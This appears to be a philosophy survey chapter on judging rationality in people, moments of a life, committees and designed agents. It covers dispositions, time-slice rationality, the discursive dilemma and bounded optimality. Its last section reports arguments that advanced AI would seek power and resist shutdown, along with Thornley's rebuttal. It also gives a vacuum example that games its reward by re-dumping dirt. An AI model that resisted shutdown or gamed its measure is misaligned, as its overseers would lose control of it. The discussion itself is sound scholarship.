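Some invented numbers show what is wrong with this. Let knowledge be worth 1, a belief that is true by luck 0, a false belief −1, and having no opinion 0. Suppose that experts' warnings of this kind are usually right, and that the relevant situations divide as follows:

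| Original belief | Share of situations | Value of keeping it | Value of suspending judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and well reasoned | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| True despite bad reasoning | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| False | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |

Keeping the belief scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.2, while suspending judgment scores 0. Keeping the belief only when the warning was mistaken would be even better, but people can't do that, because reasoning impaired by a lack of oxygen can feel normal. So Lobelia is open to criticism for keeping her belief, even though it is true. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks Lobelia may still know that Penelope did it.

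The same approach applies to a lucky choice. Lasonen-Aarnio's *Perspectives and Good Dispositions* discusses a case in which ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts as floodwater rises. Your evidence makes each shaft equally likely. If you block the right shaft, all ten survive, and if you block the wrong one, all ten drown. If you block neither, nine survive. Suppose someone blocks the first shaft on a hunch and saves everyone. No human could be disposed to follow such hunches only when they were right, and people who followed them in many cases like this one would save an average of five miners per case instead of nine.

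The second doctor is in the same position as the person with the hunch. His habit gave the right diagnosis today, but it would give wrong ones on most days, and he could easily have a better habit. The tired doctor's belief also gets a negative verdict. Lasonen-Aarnio notes that climbers learn to check their knots every time, because a climber who is tired enough to make a mistake may also be too tired to notice it. A doctor could similarly make it a rule to give test results more weight than her impressions late in a shift.

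However, the score depends on which situations we count as relevant. The way the doctor forms beliefs may do very well if we include all her working hours, but badly if we include only the last hours of long shifts. Lasonen-Aarnio accepts that which situations are relevant can vary with the interests of the person making the judgment. Two people who disagree about the doctor may therefore have different situations in mind.

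Her verdicts also differ from blame. If Lobelia's community had taught her to treat stubbornness as a virtue, we might not blame her for ignoring the warning, but she would still be showing a bad disposition.

### Rationality as a virtue

We may learn little about what someone is generally like from a bad disposition that shows itself once. Wedgwood treats rationality as a virtue and compares it with justice, which helps connect judgments about beliefs with judgments about people. Aristotle thinks a just person does what is just from a firm and settled character. Similarly, someone can believe what it is rational for her to believe, be rational in believing it, and be a rational person.

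The second doctor does only the first of these. The tired doctor's belief about the infection was not rational for her, and she was not rational in holding it, but she can still be a rational person. Similarly, an honest woman who tells one lie under pressure has acted dishonestly, but she has not become a dishonest person.

Drawing conclusions about someone from a single success is just as risky, even when the success isn't luck. Lasonen-Aarnio describes an unkind person with a soft spot, who on one occasion responds well to the needs of people around him. His act deserves a good verdict, although he lacks the virtue of kindness. Someone who is still learning to be kind may also manage it only some of the time. Similarly, a superstitious gambler may assess evidence carefully when he buys a car. His beliefs about the car are rational, and it would be unfair to deny this because of how he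 behaves at the casino.

Treating rationality as a virtue can give a different verdict from Audi's account. Suppose that the scrambler stays on for a month and ruins most of Innocent's reasoning. A large share of her new beliefs will be irrational, so on Audi's account she may no longer count as a rational person. But if she would reason well again as soon as the device was switched off, she seems to have kept the virtue. Both verdicts are useful. The first matters to someone relying on her calculations this month, and the second to someone deciding whether to hire her after the device has gone. The second verdict gets harder to defend the longer the device stays on. If it ran for the rest of her life, it would be strange to insist that she had remained an excellent reasoner throughout.

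Tiredness is more common than a brain-scrambler, and a person can plan for it. The hospital's audit showed that mistakes are common late in a long shift, so the doctor's lapse may be weak evidence about her in particular. But if she knows about the audit, she can ask a colleague to check her late diagnoses. If she never does, she has a fault in how she manages her own thinking, even when she is well rested.

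## Judging a moment of a life, or a group

The colleagues who call the tired doctor a rational person are judging someone who has existed for decades. Some philosophers think a whole life is too long a span to judge, because the requirements of rationality apply to people only as they are at a given moment. Others think groups can also be judged, because some have beliefs and aims of their own.

In *Summary*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2017) says that, for judging rationality, your earlier and later selves are related in the same way as two different people. On this view, a person's life is like a group whose members exist one after another.

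### The fickle physicist

Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* begins with a physicist called Frank. At breakfast Frank is fairly sure that one interpretation of quantum mechanics is right. He switches to a second by mid-morning, a third by lunch and a fourth by tea, without any new evidence. Other physicists in the example, at a conference, hold at least a dozen interpretations between them. Frank seems irrational, but the physicists at the conference may all be rational. The contrast suggests that people must keep their own opinions stable but need not agree with one another.

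Hedden explains the contrast differently. The physicists may disagree because they have different evidence. Frank has the same evidence at breakfast and at lunch, so his opinion should be the same at both times, just as two people with the same evidence should agree.

A time-slice is a person as he or she is at one moment. Hedden's theory, time-slice rationality, makes two claims:

- **Synchronicity:** What attitudes you ought to have at one time does not directly depend on what attitudes you have at other times.
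- **Impartiality:** When you work out what attitudes to have, your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

The word "directly" allows your past thinking to affect what you ought to believe now through the memories it has left you with.

Impartiality fits some everyday cases well. If you expect to be drunk tonight and confident that you can drive home, you shouldn't share that confidence now, just as you shouldn't take it from a drunk stranger. But if you know that you will be optimistic about your health once you read your blood test results, you should be optimistic already. This is because your later self will be less clear-headed than you are now in the first case and better informed in the second.

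### Copies and lost memories

Hedden's main target is conditionalization, the standard rule for updating credences. Suppose a person learns *E* and nothing more. Her new credence in a hypothesis *H* should equal the credence she previously had in *H* on the supposition that *E* was true:

P₁(*H*) = P₀(*H* | *E*)

Here P₀ stands for her credences before she learned *E*, and P₁ for her credences afterwards.

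Conditionalization applies only if the earlier and later credences belong to the same person, and Hedden thinks this is a mistake. He imagines a machine that scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and makes exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as one copy, both or neither. If the Los Angeles copy learns something new, Hedden thinks we can tell what she ought to believe from her evidence alone. Under conditionalization, we would first have to decide whether she is the woman from New York.

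A defender could replace identity with psychological continuity, which both copies have with the original. Hedden replies that continuity comes in degrees, which seem hard to fit into the formula. He also asks why continuity with an earlier person should affect what someone ought to believe, since it usually isn't evidence about the question she is considering.

His other argument starts from the idea that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly from your own perspective, which he takes to be your present state of mind. He uses an example from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The guardians of Shangri La toss a fair coin to decide whether you will travel there through the mountains or by sea. If you go by sea, then when you arrive they will replace your memory of the journey with a false memory of travelling through the mountains. You know all this in advance.

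Suppose you go by the mountains. You can see them on the way, so you should be certain of your route. Once you arrive, you would have the same memory whichever way you had come, so your credence that you came by the mountains should fall to 0.5. But you have learned nothing new about your route, so conditionalization keeps you certain. Ordinary forgetting raises the same problem. You are sure what you had for breakfast today, and conditionalization would keep you sure in ten years, when you no longer remember.

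These examples show that conditionalization cannot be a complete account of changing one's mind. Earlier credences could still matter under a more modest rule that applies only when someone gains evidence and loses none.

### A test that changes nothing

Ines, a water inspector, has a credence of 0.5 that a village well is contaminated. She uses a test strip that turns blue in 80% of contaminated wells and 20% of clean ones. It turns blue, which is four times as likely if the well is contaminated as if it is clean. Updating gives:

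(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

But Ines keeps her credence at 0.5. She has forgotten nothing and has no special reason to distrust the strip.

Under conditionalization, this is irrational because her new credence doesn't fit her old ones. Hedden has to find the fault in her present state of mind, so he relies on Uniqueness, the principle that any total body of evidence makes exactly one state of belief rational. If Uniqueness is true, there is a single rational set of starting credences, P, and a person's credence in *H* should always be P(*H* | *E*), where *E* is all the evidence she has now. If Ines's evidence supported 0.5 before the test, it supports 0.8 now. Her credence would be just as wrong if she had come into existence a second ago with the same evidence.

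Without Uniqueness, Hedden's theory may not imply any fault. Suppose Ines's evidence before the test permitted any credence from 0.2 to 0.5. A colleague who started at 0.2 and updated correctly would now be at (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5. So the evidence permitted a credence of 0.5 both before and after the test. Ines ignored the test and stayed at 0.5, yet each of her credences is acceptable on its own.

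The two approaches can also disagree when Uniqueness is true. Suppose the earlier evidence supported only 0.2, so Ines's initial credence was too high. The evidence now supports 0.5, which is her current credence, but she reached it by making two mistakes.

| What her evidence supported before the test | What it supports now | Staying at 0.5, by conditionalization | Staying at 0.5, by her present evidence |
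|---|---|---|---|
| Only 0.5 | Only 0.8 | Irrational | Irrational |
| Only 0.2 | Only 0.5 | Irrational | Rational |
| Anything from 0.2 to 0.5 | Anything from 0.5 to 0.8 | Irrational | Rational |

The second row supports Hedden's view, because if Ines conditionalized, she would move to 0.8 and carry her first mistake forward. The third row is a problem for him unless he can show that such cases don't arise.

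Hedden gives two main reasons for accepting Uniqueness: evidence cannot support the same claim to two different degrees, and someone who thinks it permits several credences has to regard her own as arbitrary. An opponent can point to jurors who hear the same case and reasonably disagree. Hedden replies that jurors bring different background knowledge, so they rarely have the same total evidence. He adds that a juror can fall short of ideal rationality without being unreasonable in the ordinary sense.

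When the evidence does leave a range open, he says Ines should adopt the whole range, from 0.2 to 0.5 before the test and from 0.5 to 0.8 after it, because picking exactly 0.5 goes beyond her evidence. This deals with the third row, but it implies that a great many ordinary, exact credences are irrational.

Hedden offers people who reject Uniqueness a weaker proposal, that at each moment a person ought not to be disposed to drop her credences in favour of others. This would count against Frank, who changes his mind all the time. It might excuse Ines, who may have a good disposition but once failed to act on it.

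### Losing money to yourself

Defenders of conditionalization argue that anyone who breaks it can be led to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a bookmaker knows in advance that Ines will stay at 0.5 if the strip turns blue. He offers her two bets before the test, and a third afterwards if the strip is blue.

| Bet | Blue, contaminated | Blue, clean | Not blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, before the test | +$20 | −$80 | $0 |
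| Second, before the test | +$15 | +$15 | −$15 |
| Third, after a blue result | −$50 | +$50 | Not offered |
| Total | −$15 | −$15 | −$15 |

Each bet has an expected value of zero by the credences she has when he offers it, so an extra cent is enough to make her accept. She loses almost $15 whatever happens.

Hedden replies that the argument assumes what it has to prove. He compares the bets to a Prisoner's Dilemma, with Ines before the test as one prisoner and Ines after it as the other. Each expects to do better by accepting her bets, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither had accepted. When two people end up in this situation, we don't conclude that either was irrational. Hedden sees no reason to judge two time-slices of one person differently.

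Unlike prisoners, who usually care only about themselves, people care about their own futures. Hedden answers that this doesn't matter here, because the earlier and later Ines want the same thing and disagree only about which bets will get it. This is a fair reply to the betting argument, but Ines's failure to respond to the strip looks like a mistake even if nobody offers her a bet.

In *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, Doody (2019) uses two game shows to give a different explanation of why losses over time look foolish. In the first, you know that box A contains a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. You slightly prefer the beach, so you put a $50 voucher in box B. Moments later you change your mind and take the skiing holiday without the voucher. In the second show, you don't know which box contains the holiday you prefer, but there is a five-in-six chance that it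 is in box B. You put the voucher there, find out that the holiday is in box A, and take that box without the voucher.

You give up $50 in both shows after a reasonable gamble, but only the first choice seems irrational. Doody's explanation is that in the first show you could have hidden your bad luck by taking the beach holiday and telling a story in which your preferences never changed. People have a lasting desire to tell believable and flattering stories about themselves, and it is irrational to serve this desire badly for no good reason. The apparent requirement to be consistent over time would then come from something you want now.

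This could explain the vouchers, but it fits Ines less well. She might be alone at the well with nobody to impress, and her mistake was ignoring a test result.

### Reasoning takes time

Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, accepts that a person's state of mind at a moment may settle what she ought to believe at that moment. He denies that this rules out requirements that apply over time. Reasoning, like movement, happens over a period, and nobody can break the order "Don't move!" in a single instant. The ancient philosopher Zeno overlooked this when he argued that an arrow never moves, because at each instant it only occupies its own space.

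Podgorski suggests that requirements over time govern processes in which one mental state causes another. Hlobil (2015), in *There Are Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, also argues for such requirements from the fact that there are norms of reasoning. On Podgorski's version, we need to know only how the present state of mind of the copy in Los Angeles came from earlier ones, not whether she is the woman from New York. This also explains why psychological continuity would matter.

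In one of his examples, a woman gets new evidence and starts to reason from it, but lightning strikes her halfway through and she forgets the evidence and stops. Elsewhere, lightning strikes another woman and leaves her brain as if she were halfway through the same reasoning, which she then finishes. Their states of mind, put end to end, match those of a third woman who reasons without interruption. But only the third woman forms a belief in response to her evidence, and we would miss this if we looked at each moment separately.

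In another example, Podgorski's friend Minnie lies about nearly everything but superstitiously keeps any promise she makes on the thirteenth of the month. On the thirteenth she promises to come to his party. He begins to form the belief that she will come, but forgets the date at the exact moment the belief is complete. His evidence at that moment suggests she won't come. Podgorski thinks it was still rational to form the belief, because he had no chance to react to the change in his evidence.

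Hedden (2016), in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, finds these cases unconvincing but accepts that there may be requirements on reasoning. He holds that any such requirements would be derivative, because a pattern of reasoning is rational only to the extent that it tends to help people meet the requirements that apply at each moment.

This reply works for the first version of Minnie's promise. Using all one's evidence usually leads to beliefs that fit it, so the reasoning was good even though, by bad luck, the resulting belief did not fit the evidence at that moment. Podgorski also describes a version in which he knows beforehand that he is about to forget the date. He can then predict that using what he knows will leave him with a belief that his later evidence doesn't support. It still seems rational for him to use it, since he has good reason to think that Minnie will come. Hedden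 could say that what matters is how such reasoning usually turns out, but this is less convincing when the person knows that his case is an exception.

Podgorski also doubts that Uniqueness can explain what is wrong with Frank. If a person's evidence depends on what he believes, Frank's evidence changes whenever his opinions do. If his evidence consists of what he knows, changing his mind so often may destroy some of his knowledge. If it consists only of his experiences at that moment, it supports very little. Hedden needs an account on which evidence is rich enough to support our ordinary beliefs but does not change whenever Frank changes his mind.

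### Professor Lucky

Lenman (2017), in *Reasons without Humans*, objects that a theory based only on whether people get things right at each moment leaves out how they reach their beliefs and decisions. He imagines Professor Lucky, who forms all her beliefs and makes all her decisions at random. By an enormous fluke, she always believes exactly what her evidence supports and decides exactly as she should. Lenman thinks she obviously isn't rational.

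Hedden can agree, because Professor Lucky's beliefs are rational for her but she is not rational in holding them. He also suggests that an agent is rational to the extent that she tends to have beliefs that meet both conditions, so his theory does not have to count her as rational. But it excludes her because she fails the second condition, which *Doxastic Processes and Responsibility* (2015), a chapter of his book, treats as derivative.

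According to Lenman, Hedden uses Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays to show that some preferences are irrational in themselves. But the man may seem irrational because he starts to care about the pain once Tuesday arrives, and Hedden cannot count that change as a fault. We could remove the change by imagining a man who doesn't mind pain even during a Tuesday, but he would be so strange that Lenman doubts we can confidently call him irrational. Hedden believes that only one set of ultimate preferences is rational, so he could insist that the man's preferences on Monday are wrong by themselves. But that belief is a much stronger claim than the example was meant to support.

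More broadly, Lenman complains that the theory describes ideal creatures who never need to reason. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) proposes that people, who are less ideal, are required to fill in the details of their unfinished plans. Someone who decides to take a degree, for instance, has to choose a subject at some point, but there may be no particular moment at which she goes wrong by not having chosen.

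### Three consistent members and an inconsistent committee

We can also compare a group to a single person. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right, and that we can judge them much as we judge people. They begin with a problem about voting.

Suppose the hospital's management committee has three members and votes on three claims:

- ***p*:** Long shifts cause many of the hospital's diagnostic errors.
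- **If *p*, then *q*:** If long shifts cause many of the errors, the hospital should shorten them.
- ***q*:** The hospital should shorten its shifts.

For simplicity, "if *p*, then *q*" is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false.

| Member | *p* | If *p*, then *q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baker | Yes | No | No |
| Chen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

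Baker agrees that long shifts cause errors but thinks the extra handovers would do more harm. Chen would shorten the shifts if they were to blame, but thinks errors rise at night because the patients are sicker. Each member's views are consistent, yet one majority accepts that long shifts cause errors, another accepts that the shifts should be shortened if they do, and a third rejects shortening them. Pettit called this problem the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already described a similar problem in courts, where most judges can accept each condition for holding a defendant liable while most also find that he isn't liable.

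The relative who complained that the hospital behaved irrationally could therefore be right about the committee and wrong about everyone on it.

### Why no simple voting rule will do

Majority voting is not the only rule with this problem. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit considered any group of two or more people who judge *p*, *q*, a compound of them such as "if *p*, then *q*", and the negations of all these claims. They proved that no rule for turning the members' judgments into group judgments can meet all four of these conditions:

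- **Universal domain:** The rule works for every possible combination of members' views, as long as each member's views are consistent and complete.
- **Collective rationality:** The group's judgments are always consistent and complete, so it accepts either each claim or its negation.
- **Anonymity:** All members count equally, so it makes no difference who holds which views.
- **Systematicity:** The group's judgment on a claim depends only on what members think of that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

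The committee's votes show why. Two members accept *p*, two accept "if *p*, then *q*", and two accept not-*q*. By anonymity it doesn't matter which two members accept a claim, and by systematicity it doesn't matter which claim they accept, so the committee must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it must accept their negations, because its judgments must be complete. It then contradicts itself too, because it accepts not-*p* and *q* but denies "if *p*, then *q*", which is false only if *p* is true and *q* is false.

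Larger committees with an odd number of members can produce the same pattern. A committee with an even number has a simpler problem, because its members can split equally over *p*. Then *p* and not-*p* have the same support, so the rule must accept both or neither.

A group that wants consistent views therefore has to give up one of the conditions. It could drop anonymity and let Adams decide everything. It could require unanimity and leave some questions open, but this committee would then have no view on any of the three claims. It could use discussion to bring members' opinions closer, which sometimes works but isn't guaranteed to. List and Pettit think the most promising choice is usually to give up systematicity and treat some claims differently from others.

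### Letting the reasons decide

The premise-based procedure does this. The committee votes on *p* and on "if *p*, then *q*", and accepts whatever follows. Both pass by two votes to one, so the committee concludes that the hospital should shorten its shifts, although two of its three members disagree.

The committee could instead vote only on *q* and keep the long shifts. That respects what most members want, but the committee then can't justify its decision with reasons that most of them accept. This matters when it has to explain itself to staff or makes related decisions later. Suppose it accepted *p* in January and "if *p*, then *q*" in March, and *q* comes up in May. If it follows the majority in May, its record will be inconsistent, even though no member has changed her mind.

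The premise-based procedure also has weaknesses. The result can depend on which claims the committee treats as premises. The procedure also gives members a reason to vote dishonestly. Baker believes *p*, but if he votes against it, *p* fails, and so does the argument for shorter shifts, which is the result he wants.

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit describe an agent as a system that has aims and representations of the world, and can act on the basis of both to change the world. A suitably organised group can meet this description. Its attitudes depend on its members, because nothing else could produce them, but its attitude to a particular claim can differ from the one most members hold, or even the one they all hold.

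The same holds for a group's rationality. Under majority voting, three consistent members produced an inconsistent committee. Inconsistent members can also produce a consistent one. Suppose all three members accept *p* and "if *p*, then *q*" but reject *q*. Each is inconsistent, but under the premise-based procedure the committee accepts *q* and its views are consistent. So we can't tell whether a group is rational just by counting its rational members, since we also need to know how it reaches its views.

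Consistency is only the structural standard of rationality. A committee that validly derives its conclusion from two badly supported premises still does poorly on the substantive standard.

### Does the committee believe anything?

The philosopher Anthony Quinton argued in 1975 that talk of what groups believe is metaphorical. He thought that people who say the industrial working class is determined to resist a law are speaking indirectly about what all or most industrial workers think.

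The committee using the premise-based procedure is a counterexample to this, because it holds that the shifts should be shorter while most of its members think the opposite. A sceptic can reply with a more complicated translation, on which "the committee believes *q*" perhaps means that most members accept each premise and that they have agreed to treat what follows from the premises as the official position. On this view only the members have beliefs, and what the committee has is a policy.

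List and Pettit's answer is close to Dennett's account of what it takes to be a believer. If the committee keeps to its conclusions, reasons from them and acts on them, we can predict what it will do by treating it as having beliefs. Such predictions may still work after Adams, Baker and Chen have all retired. A sceptic who thinks belief requires consciousness will not be satisfied, but she will then have to explain why consistency matters so much for a committee that has no beliefs.

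The answer works better for some groups than for others. If the committee passes contradictory motions and acts on whichever one somebody remembers, treating it as having beliefs does little to help us predict what it will do. It may then have no definite beliefs that could be irrational. A group can be irrational, rather than merely disorganised, only if it is usually consistent enough for its failures to stand out.

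Forcehimes's test is stricter, because it requires reasoning in which someone recognises that one thing supports another. A committee that applies a fixed formula may not pass. Pettit and List also discuss a more reflective procedure, in which a group votes on each claim, checks the result against its earlier judgments, and discusses what to change if they conflict. The members then consider what the group's views support, as well as what their own views support. This looks much more like reasoning by the group, although the individual members do all the thinking.

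The Frankfurt conference does none of this. Its physicists contradict one another, but nobody calls the conference inconsistent, because it has no shared view. Frank's life is more like the committee's. At tea he remembers what he concluded at lunch, and what he did about it still affects him. So even if Hedden is right that a person's time-slices are related to one another as different people are, it does not follow that we can judge only one of them at a time. Some groups are organised well enough for us to judge them as a whole, and most people's lives are far better organised than most committees.

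Hedden can reply that verdicts on a whole life are derivative, as he says verdicts on reasoning are. But if Ines's evidence permitted a range of credences, neither of her time-slices was at fault, just as no member of the committee was. Anyone who still finds the committee irrational has some reason to find Ines irrational too, unless Uniqueness rules out her case.

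## Judging a designed agent by its choices, its preferences or its program

The hospital committee could have avoided contradicting itself with a different voting procedure. People who design a machine have more freedom, because they choose the whole procedure it uses to turn information into action. We can judge the machine by the acts it chooses, by the preferences those acts reveal, or by its program. These verdicts can differ, because the best program for a machine with limited time may regularly choose acts that are not the best available.

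### The textbook definition

The chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* defines an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators, such as wheels or a screen. What is rational for an agent depends on its performance measure (the rule for scoring results), its initial knowledge, the actions it can take and everything it has perceived so far. A rational agent picks the act with the highest expected score. This is the rule used in Nina's umbrella table, with a performance measure in place of her values.

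One of the chapter's agents is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It cleans the square it is on if that square is dirty, and otherwise moves to the other one. If it earns a point for every clean square at every moment, it is rational, because no other agent could expect to do better. If it also loses a point for each move, the same machine is irrational, because it keeps moving back and forth after both squares are clean. If the designer instead rewards it for the amount of dirt it picks up, a rational machine might clean the floor, tip the dirt out and clean the floor again. By the textbook definition, that machine's choices are rational, and the mistake is in the measure the designer chose.

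The definition leaves out the effort of working out which act is best. Savage noticed a similar gap in his own theory of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes his example of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from what she already knows, so the theory requires her to calculate it before betting, even if the calculation would cost more than the prize.

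### Good answers and good ways of finding them

Herbert Simon thought that economists and psychologists meant different things by "rational". In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, he calls behaviour substantively rational when it is appropriate for achieving given goals under given conditions, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. Of the facts about a person, only her goals matter to substantive rationality in Simon's sense. It therefore differs from the substantive standard of the earlier sections, which depends on the reasons and evidence she has.

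For some problems the difference hardly matters. Finding the cheapest diet that contains enough of each nutrient is a standard mathematical problem that a computer can solve exactly. Simon contrasts this with a salesman who wants the shortest route through a list of cities. With 20 cities there are about 60 million billion round trips, too many to compare. A salesman who happens to guess the shortest route is substantively but not procedurally rational. One who uses a sensible rule of thumb and ends up with a slightly longer route is procedurally but not substantively rational.

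Chess experts deal with the same difficulty by searching selectively. According to Simon, they seldom consider as many as 100 lines of play before they move, and they stop when they find a move that is good enough, which he called satisficing.

"Good enough" needs an independent standard, though. Otherwise, a player who accepts the first legal move she sees has also found a good enough move by her own standard. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian object that Simon's work describes how real people and firms decide but gives no general account of how a limited agent should decide. They want a standard that some real machine can meet and that separates good procedures from bad ones.

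### Four standards for a machine

Suppose a warehouse robot makes the same kind of decision thousands of times a day, and each second it spends thinking costs 0.5 points. It has two ways of deciding. A quick rule takes 1 second and picks an act worth 7 points. A full search takes 10 seconds and finds the best act, which is worth 10. The net results are:

- **Quick rule:** 7 − 1 × 0.5 = 6.5
- **Full search:** 10 − 10 × 0.5 = 5

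Russell and Subramanian compare four standards that someone might apply to such a machine.

| Standard | What a machine must do to meet it | In the robot's case |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Take the best act at every instant, given its information | Take the act worth 10 immediately, which neither method can do |
| Calculative rationality | Eventually return the act that was best when it started thinking | Run the full search and net 5 |
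| Metalevel rationality | Find the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision | Work out that the quick rule is better, then run it |
| Bounded optimality | Run the program that does best on this machine | Run the quick rule and net 6.5 |

No real machine in a complicated world can be perfectly rational, because calculation takes time. A calculatively rational machine can exist but may be useless. Russell and Subramanian say that a chess program of this kind would choose the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, in which case it would lose on time.

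Metalevel rationality counts the time spent thinking against the value of the result, as the mathematician I. J. Good had proposed in 1971. But deciding how long to think also takes time. If the robot spends 2 seconds comparing its two methods before it runs the quick rule, it nets 7 − 3 × 0.5 = 5.5, which is less than if it had run the rule immediately. Adding another level of deliberation to decide whether the comparison is worthwhile would take even more time.

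Bounded optimality ends this regress because it applies to the whole program. The program's score already reflects all the time it takes, including any time spent deciding how to decide. A bounded-optimal program may still compare methods if its problems vary enough to make the comparison worthwhile. This robot's problems do not, so its best program always runs the quick rule and picks an act worth 7 when one worth 10 is available.

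### The formal definition

Russell and Subramanian distinguish a program from an agent function, which specifies what an agent does after every possible series of perceptions. Running a program on a machine produces an agent function, but many agent functions can't be produced by any program that the machine can run in time.

Let **E** be a set of possible environments, each with a probability. Let *V* be the expected utility of the results across them, under a utility function the designer supplies.

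- **Perfect rationality:** The agent has the agent function *f* that maximises *V*(*f*, **E**), out of all agent functions.
- **Bounded optimality:** The agent runs the program *l* that maximises *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**), out of all programs that its machine *M* can run.

The second definition always has a solution, though the definition does not help anyone find it. Russell and Subramanian give the example of chess under tournament rules on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory. That memory holds about 67 million bits, so it can store only a finite, though enormous, number of different programs. At least one of them must have the best expected results against a given population of grandmasters.

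Whether a program is bounded-optimal also depends on the machine that runs it and on its surroundings. On hardware ten times as fast, the robot's full search would take 1 second and net 9.5 points, while the quick rule would take a tenth of a second and net 6.95. Even on the old hardware, the search would be better if each second subtracted less than a third of a point.

### A sorting machine with a deadline

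Russell and Subramanian work out the best programs for some simple machines. One sorts mail and has to read each address before the next letter arrives, which happens at an unpredictable time. In their smaller example with the same structure, a machine has three rules, and a signal to act is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds. When it comes, the machine uses the best answer it has so far.

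| Rule | Time it needs | Quality of its answer |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| R2 | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| R3 | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

R3 gives the best answers, but it finishes before the signal only 30% of the time, so running it alone has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the machine runs R1 and then R2, it has R1's answer from 2 to 7 seconds and R2's answer after that, for an expected value of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. No other program does better, although running R2 alone does equally well. In a simulation of the mail sorter, which chose from 40 neural networks of different speeds, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network when letters came every 10 seconds.

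Exact results like these are hard to get for more complicated machines, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. They borrow the idea from the study of algorithms, where researchers usually ignore constant differences in speed and ask how running time grows as problems get larger. Let *V**(*l*, *M*, *n*) be the lowest value that program *l* gets on machine *M* in any environment of complexity *n*. The program meets the looser standard if there are fixed numbers *k* and *n*₀ such that, for every rival program *l*′ and every *n* greater than *n*₀:

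*V**(*l*, *kM*, *n*) ≥ *V**(*l*′, *M*, *n*)

Here *kM* is the same machine running *k* times as fast. The program needs only this constant speedup to do at least as well as any rival on the original machine, however complex the environment becomes. A second version uses average results instead of the worst ones.

The looser standard makes it possible to build programs that work under many kinds of time pressure. For the three-rule machine, Russell and Subramanian's method finds the best program for a fixed deadline of 1 second, then 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and runs these programs one after another. The combined program does nothing, runs R1 twice and then runs R3. Despite the repetition, on a machine four times as fast it produces R3's answer in under 3 seconds, and at every moment it does at least as well as the best program on the original machine.

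But the standard can also be lenient. In the average version, with only the robot's two methods to compare, both the quick rule and the full search pass. The full search passes with a *k* of about 1.43, since 10 − 5/1.43 is roughly 6.5. Someone choosing a program for today's robot needs the strict standard, which distinguishes between the two methods.

### Is the act rational if the program is?

Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, concludes that the notion of a rational action does not make sense for a bounded system. In his view, the question of what a machine should do when it can't calculate what it should do has no answer, and we can ask only which configuration would do best on average.

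This avoids the mistake that Parfit found in Gauthier's theory, because Russell gives no verdict on the act at all.

It also gives up a useful judgment about individual acts. Suppose the robot's memory contains the full solution to one decision in every thousand, left over from earlier work. Checking the memory would take 0.2 seconds and lose 0.1 points per decision. A successful check would gain 3.5 points, because the robot would get 10 without running the quick rule. The average gain is only 0.0035 points per decision, far less than the 0.1 lost, so the best program never checks. Once in a thousand decisions, the robot therefore takes an act worth 7 when its memory contains a solution worth 10. The designers were right not to add the check, but we can still sensibly say that on this occasion the robot's own information supported a different act, just as the tired doctor's blood test supported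 a different diagnosis, whatever we think of her habits.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* distinguishes theories on which cognitive limits are irrelevant to how agents ought to think from theories that try to account for them. A philosopher who holds the first kind of theory can instead keep perfect rationality as the standard and say that the robot falls short of it through no fault of its designers. This description is consistent, but it doesn't help the designers, since every program they could install falls short.

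Russell says that bounded optimality has also led many people to reinterpret evidence of human irrationality as evidence that the mind runs a good program for limited hardware. *Resource-rational analysis* likewise aims to reconcile people's impressive abilities with their apparent irrationality. Russell himself says that these explanations work "if you make enough assumptions". They need independent evidence of the brain's limits, because a researcher who can freely adjust the assumed limits could make almost any mistake look optimal.

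### Must a capable agent be coherent?

Another way to judge a designed agent is to set its program aside and look at its preferences. Some AI safety researchers have argued that we can predict the structure of these preferences before anyone builds the agent. Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 that a system will have weaknesses that cost it resources unless it maximises expected utility. Yudkowsky later wrote that a large family of "coherence theorems" supports the same conclusion. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

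1. Unless an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility, it is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, which is one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, they will act as if they maximise expected utility.

People who make this argument often go on to suggest that such agents would try to gain power and resist being shut down, so it matters a good deal whether the argument is right.

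Thornley replies that no theorem establishes the first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's representation theorem identifies which preferences fit an expected-utility formula, but it is not about losses. Dutch book arguments are, but they restrict only an agent's credences. The complete class theorem links avoiding dominated strategies to maximising expected utility, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

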